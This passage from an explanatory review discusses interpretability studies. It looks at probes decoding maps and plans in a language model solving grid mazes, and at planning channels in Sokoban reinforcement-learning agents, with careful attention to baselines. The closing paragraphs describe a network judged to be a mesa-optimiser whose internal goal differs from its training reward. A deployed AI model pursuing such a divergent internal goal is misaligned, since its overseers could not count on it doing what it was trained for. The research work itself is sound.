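The model was less robust to useless keys, such as the one it collected in 17% of trials without a door. Its tendency to err toward that key needs its own baseline, the share of the available wrong moves that led toward it. In another grid, two equally short paths led to the goal and one of them had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. Arghal and colleagues paired these runs with runs in an identical grid without the key:

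| | With the key | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 71.4% | 75.5% |
| Optimal moves | 76.0% | 74.3% |

If the model would otherwise pick each path half the time, 67.3% in about 100 runs is too high to be a coincidence. But the model may have preferred that side anyway, and Arghal and colleagues don't say how often it took the same path in the control grid. The paired runs shared 65.6% of their squares, which they interpret as a substantial effect of the key. Two runs without a key could differ as much, since the model picks its moves partly at random. The difference in success is also small enough to be due to chance.

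### Reading maps and plans

Arghal and colleagues then trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. Each probe took activations and a square's coordinates as input and classified the square as open, a wall, the agent, the goal or padding outside the grid. In 11 × 11 grids, a probe with a hidden layer classified 75.7% of squares correctly, and a linear probe 39.1%. The better probe usually labelled the agent and goal squares correctly, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same labels and was poor at identifying walls.

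Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its first predictions to guess the later ones. All these results are correlational, and several need a stricter baseline than random guessing:

| What the probes read | Result | Random guessing | A stricter baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of square, 11 × 11 grids | 75.7% right | 20% | Always naming the most common type |
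| Agent and goal positions, 15 × 15 grids | Less than 2 steps off on average | About 9 steps off | The usual positions in training grids |
| Next move, after the model reasons | 66.5% right | 25% | The best guess from the agent's and goal's positions |
| Next five moves, before it reasons | 7.3% all right | 0.1% | Guessing that the agent will keep going straight |

The last row shows how much the baseline can matter. Suppose, for illustration, that each move repeats the previous one 70% of the time. Picking the first direction at random and predicting a straight line would then get all five moves right in 0.25 × 0.7⁴, or 6%, of cases. Against that baseline, 7.3% would be much weaker evidence of a plan.

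The prompt contains the whole grid, so a sufficiently powerful probe could itself compute the map and even the best route. To check for this, Arghal and colleagues varied the size of the plan probe. A medium-sized probe did better overall than the largest, which they take as evidence that the probes weren't solving the maze. This evidence is weak because large probes can also do worse by overfitting.

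After the model had reasoned about its move, the probes decoded the map less accurately (60%, down from 75%) but the next move more accurately (66.5%, up from 41.5%). The model has usually chosen a move by then and may rely less on the map.

The finding that 58% of the model's wrong moves suited its decoded map also needs a baseline, because a map with random errors would make some wrong moves look right. Across all moves, the decoded map predicted the model's behaviour slightly less well than the true grid did (82.5% of moves were optimal for the decoded map). Moves that were wrong for the decoded map were usually right for the true grid (61% to 87% of them, depending on grid size). Some of the apparent false beliefs may therefore be probe errors. Comparing the moves with maps that have equally large errors in random places would help settle this.

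Finally, Arghal and colleagues tried patching. They used pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal had moved, so that no move was optimal in both. Replacing one layer's activations with those from the other grid never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had decoded the map. Replacing all layers at once did change the move, but only at the words describing the grid or just before the answer. This is close to giving the model the other grid or copying the other answer, so it reveals little about the steps in between. The model's move never changed in 144 control patches where the best move stayed the same. The map may be spread over many layers and positions, but there is no evidence so far that the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves.

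### Plans inside Sokoban agents

Better causal evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push may make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. They trained linear probes to predict whether the agent would step onto each square again, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off that square, and in which direction.

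These probes did far better than probes given the raw picture of the level, so the network had already computed most of what is needed to predict its own moves. The decoded arrows often formed connected routes from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait a few steps before acting.

To test whether the routes influence the agent, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations along the short route and its vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. Random vectors of similar size served as a control. These are the shares of levels that the agent then solved by the long route:

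| Layer | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The control is important because random vectors often sent the agent the long way round. The probes' vectors did this much more reliably, which is good evidence that the agent acts on the plan they describe.

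Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied a network of the same design and found that it stores its plan in individual channels. For example, a high activation at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. When they erased the memory of the 59 channels that carry plans, the share of levels solved dropped by 57.6%. Erasing 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of plan channels reduced it by 41.3%.

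Editing these channels also controlled the agent better than editing along the directions that probes found. Edits to the channels for the agent's own movement produced the intended move in 53.2% of cases, against 20.7% for the probe. For boxes, the figures were 86.3% and 82.5%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can thus rely on a proxy feature inside the network.

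The network builds its plans by extending paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, negative activations spread back along it and another path can replace it. This is much stronger evidence of pursuing an outcome than a record of solved levels, because a collection of fixed reactions would not need to work back from the target. It doesn't show which outcome the agent pursues, though. The targets looked the same throughout training, so the agent might be planning to put boxes on targets or on anything that looks like one. Similarly, a maze agent could be planning a route to the corner where the cheese was during training.

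Taufeeque and colleagues argue that their network is a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. They also found that its internal criterion differs from the training reward. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, which favours short paths, but the activations don't record a path's length. The network picks whichever path connects to the target first as it extends its plans. This is usually the shortest path, since each round of computation adds only a few squares. The researchers intervened on the planning process so that a longer path connected first, and the agent took that path.
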